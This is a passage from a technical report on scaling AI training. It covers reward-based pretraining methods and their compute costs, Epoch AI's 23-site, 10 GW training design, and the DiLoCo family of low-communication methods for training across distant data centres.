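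The two stages may also merge. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reasons about which token comes next in an ordinary text and gets a reward for predicting it correctly. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) does the same with longer segments. *RLP* (2025) uses the improvement in the prediction as the reward:

reward = log p(next token | text and reasoning) − log p(next token | text)

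The reward is positive if the reasoning made the true next token more likely, so the method needs no separate checker. The method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter base model's average score across eight mathematics and science benchmarks by 19% when applied in the last phase of pretraining. That result doesn't establish that the method is worth the compute it would take in a frontier run.

Suppose the model writes eight 100-token passages at one position in every 1,000, with the same utilisation as in the slow-generator case. Leaving out the extra reading of the surrounding text, training would take about 3.7 times as much machine time as ordinary pretraining, and generation would make up half of that time. If the model wrote passages at one position in every 100, training would take 28 times as much machine time as ordinary pretraining, and generation would make up two thirds of it.

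Such a run would have much more work to spread across sites. But the learner also trains on the reasoning, so the tightly coupled work would grow by 80% in the first case and about ninefold in the second. Developers would have to use the method sparingly or cut ordinary pretraining to free up compute for it.

*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) examines how early in pretraining RL can begin. If RL on early checkpoints became routine, the two stages would run at the same time, and a developer that wanted them in one place would need a site with enough power for both.

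### A ten-gigawatt run across 23 sites

A larger pretraining run doesn't necessarily require a larger site. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one had enough compute. According to *multicluster training*, another page of notes, Google has also trained across data centres, with a complete copy of the model in each large group of chips.

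Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works out a much larger example, in which 4,800 km of optical fibre connects data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States. Each plant has 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and together the plants supply 10 GW. The sites combine their gradients before every update, as in ordinary pretraining.

| Quantity | Epoch's assumption or result |
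|---|---|
| Chips | about 3.7 million GPUs, at 30% utilisation |
| Model | 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active |
| Training data | 2,000 trillion tokens |
| Batch | 1.1 billion tokens |
| Calculation time per update | about 4.8 seconds |
| Link between neighbouring sites | 6 million Gb/s in each direction |
| Exchange time per update | about 0.22 seconds |
| Cost of the network | about $410 million |

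Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, so most of the exchange time goes to sending the gradients. Even if calculation stopped during each exchange, the exchanges would add less than 5% to a 100-day run. The network would cost under 1% as much as the data centres, but it would need a link capacity about 30 times that of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

The result depends heavily on the batch size, because larger batches mean fewer exchanges. Epoch extrapolated its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from research on smaller runs, while DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million. With batches that small, each update would have to take about 0.27 seconds for the run to finish in 100 days, and an exchange of 0.22 seconds would lengthen the run by about 80% unless it overlapped with calculation. Epoch also assumes that coordination inside each site is solved, and it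 doesn't expect these particular power plants to have all that capacity available.

Epoch still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power. Long links add points of failure, construction in several states requires more permits, and a future training method might need more communication than the links allow. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* takes the companies' push for giant data centres as a sign that distance substantially reduces efficiency. But it reports that Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres, so the company evidently wants both options.

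Meta's recent construction also combines them. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) describes the gigawatt-scale cluster behind the company's Muse models. The cluster has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings in Ohio and should eventually have about a million, according to Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta* (2026). Its network can link both buildings and regions. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing similar long-distance networks.

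Epoch expects single sites to have a capacity of up to about a gigawatt, and runs above 10 GW to use several linked sites. In its design, the largest site supplies only about 8% of the total power.

### Exchanging updates less often

*DiLoCo*, a method from Google DeepMind, lets sites exchange far less data. Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps without contacting the others. The sites then average their changes, apply that average to the shared weights and continue from the result. Exchanging once every 100 steps instead of after every step cuts total traffic by a factor of 100. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the resulting model can be worse than one kept synchronised throughout training.

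That loss of efficiency grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from earlier experiments that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. To match a 500 MW run at one site, an operator would then need 50% more computing capacity, or 750 MW, spread across eight sites. Each site would need about 94 MW, 80% less than the single site.

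A newer version removes most of the waiting and may remove much of the penalty. In Douillard, Rush and colleagues' *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), each group of chips trains at its own pace. The system divides the weights into 24 parts and exchanges one part at every step while training continues. A central program averages whatever has arrived, so a slow or broken group doesn't stop the others, and it gives more weight to groups that have processed more data.

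*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronised training. Average benchmark accuracy was 64.1%, against 64.4% for ordinary training, but it is unclear from the announcement whether those scores came from the four-region run.

Smaller experiments in 2026 were less favourable. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tested up to 128 copies and a better averaging method, IsoLoCo. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) varied the time between exchanges. At a much larger scale, *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained with SparseLoCo over ordinary internet connections. SparseLoCo, a method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), also compresses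 each exchange.

| Source | Model | Copies | Compared with synchronised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues | 5 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 8 | text benchmarks 69.8% against 70.1%, vision 58.8% against 58.7% |
| Douillard and colleagues | mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active | 8 | text 67.9% against 68.4%, vision 55.1% against 54.9% |
| *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* | 178 million | 128 | prediction loss about 16.5% higher with DiLoCo, 10% with IsoLoCo |
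| *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* | 160 and 600 million | 4 and 8 | 1,000 steps between exchanges had little effect on the smaller model but clearly harmed the larger one |
| *Covenant-72B* | 72 billion | many participants | "broadly competitive" with earlier centralised models, no matched run |

A single operator can avoid the conditions that produced the poor results. It would normally have a handful of sites rather than 128, and its links would allow exchanges much more often than every 1,000 steps. Douillard and colleagues updated each part of the model every 24 steps.

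The effect of model size is less certain. Douillard and colleagues report that their method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, and they found no clear loss up to 9 billion parameters. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* found that larger models tolerated long gaps less well. That could be true even if short gaps are harmless. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) suggests that implementation also matters, because its version of DiLoCo was already worse than ordinary training after pretraining, as Douillard and colleagues note. All of these models are far smaller than large developers' trillion-parameter models. Covenant-72B, the largest, was trained with about 4 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

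If the method did work at that scale, Epoch's 10 GW design would be much easier to connect. Sending one twenty-fourth of the 72-trillion-parameter model during each 4.8-second step would take about 10,000 Gb/s per site in each direction, instead of 6 million Gb/s.

Chip failures are a reason to couple chips less tightly, even within one campus. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. A single synchronised job that could continue with fewer chips spent 58% of its time on useful work. Splitting the chips into eight separate groups raised this to 88%, about 1.5 times as much. At that failure rate, the gain would offset the whole penalty that Epoch estimated for eight copies of the older DiLoCo. With 150,000 chips, the gain was much smaller, from 88% to 98%.

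The main obstacle to training over the public internet is gathering enough chips, which an operator with its own data centres has already done. According to Epoch AI, the largest runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but were still about 1,000 times smaller at the end of 2025. Based on the computing power that Bitcoin and the volunteer project Folding@home have attracted, Epoch thinks the networks behind these runs could grow by another 30 to 3,000 times, but it doesn't expect them to catch up this decade.

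The same techniques apply to the RL learner. Miahi and Belilovsky calculated that four groups training a 7-billion-parameter model with RL could keep their chips 90% busy over links of about 2.6 Gb/s, compared with 44 Gb/s for DiLoCo without compression. A large RL learner may not need DiLoCo, because it updates the weights every few minutes rather than every few seconds. If an operator split the 600 MW learner from the first table equally between two sites linked at 400 Gb/s, exchanging the 2.1 TB of gradients for a model the size of Composer 2 would take 42 seconds, or 7% of a ten-minute step.
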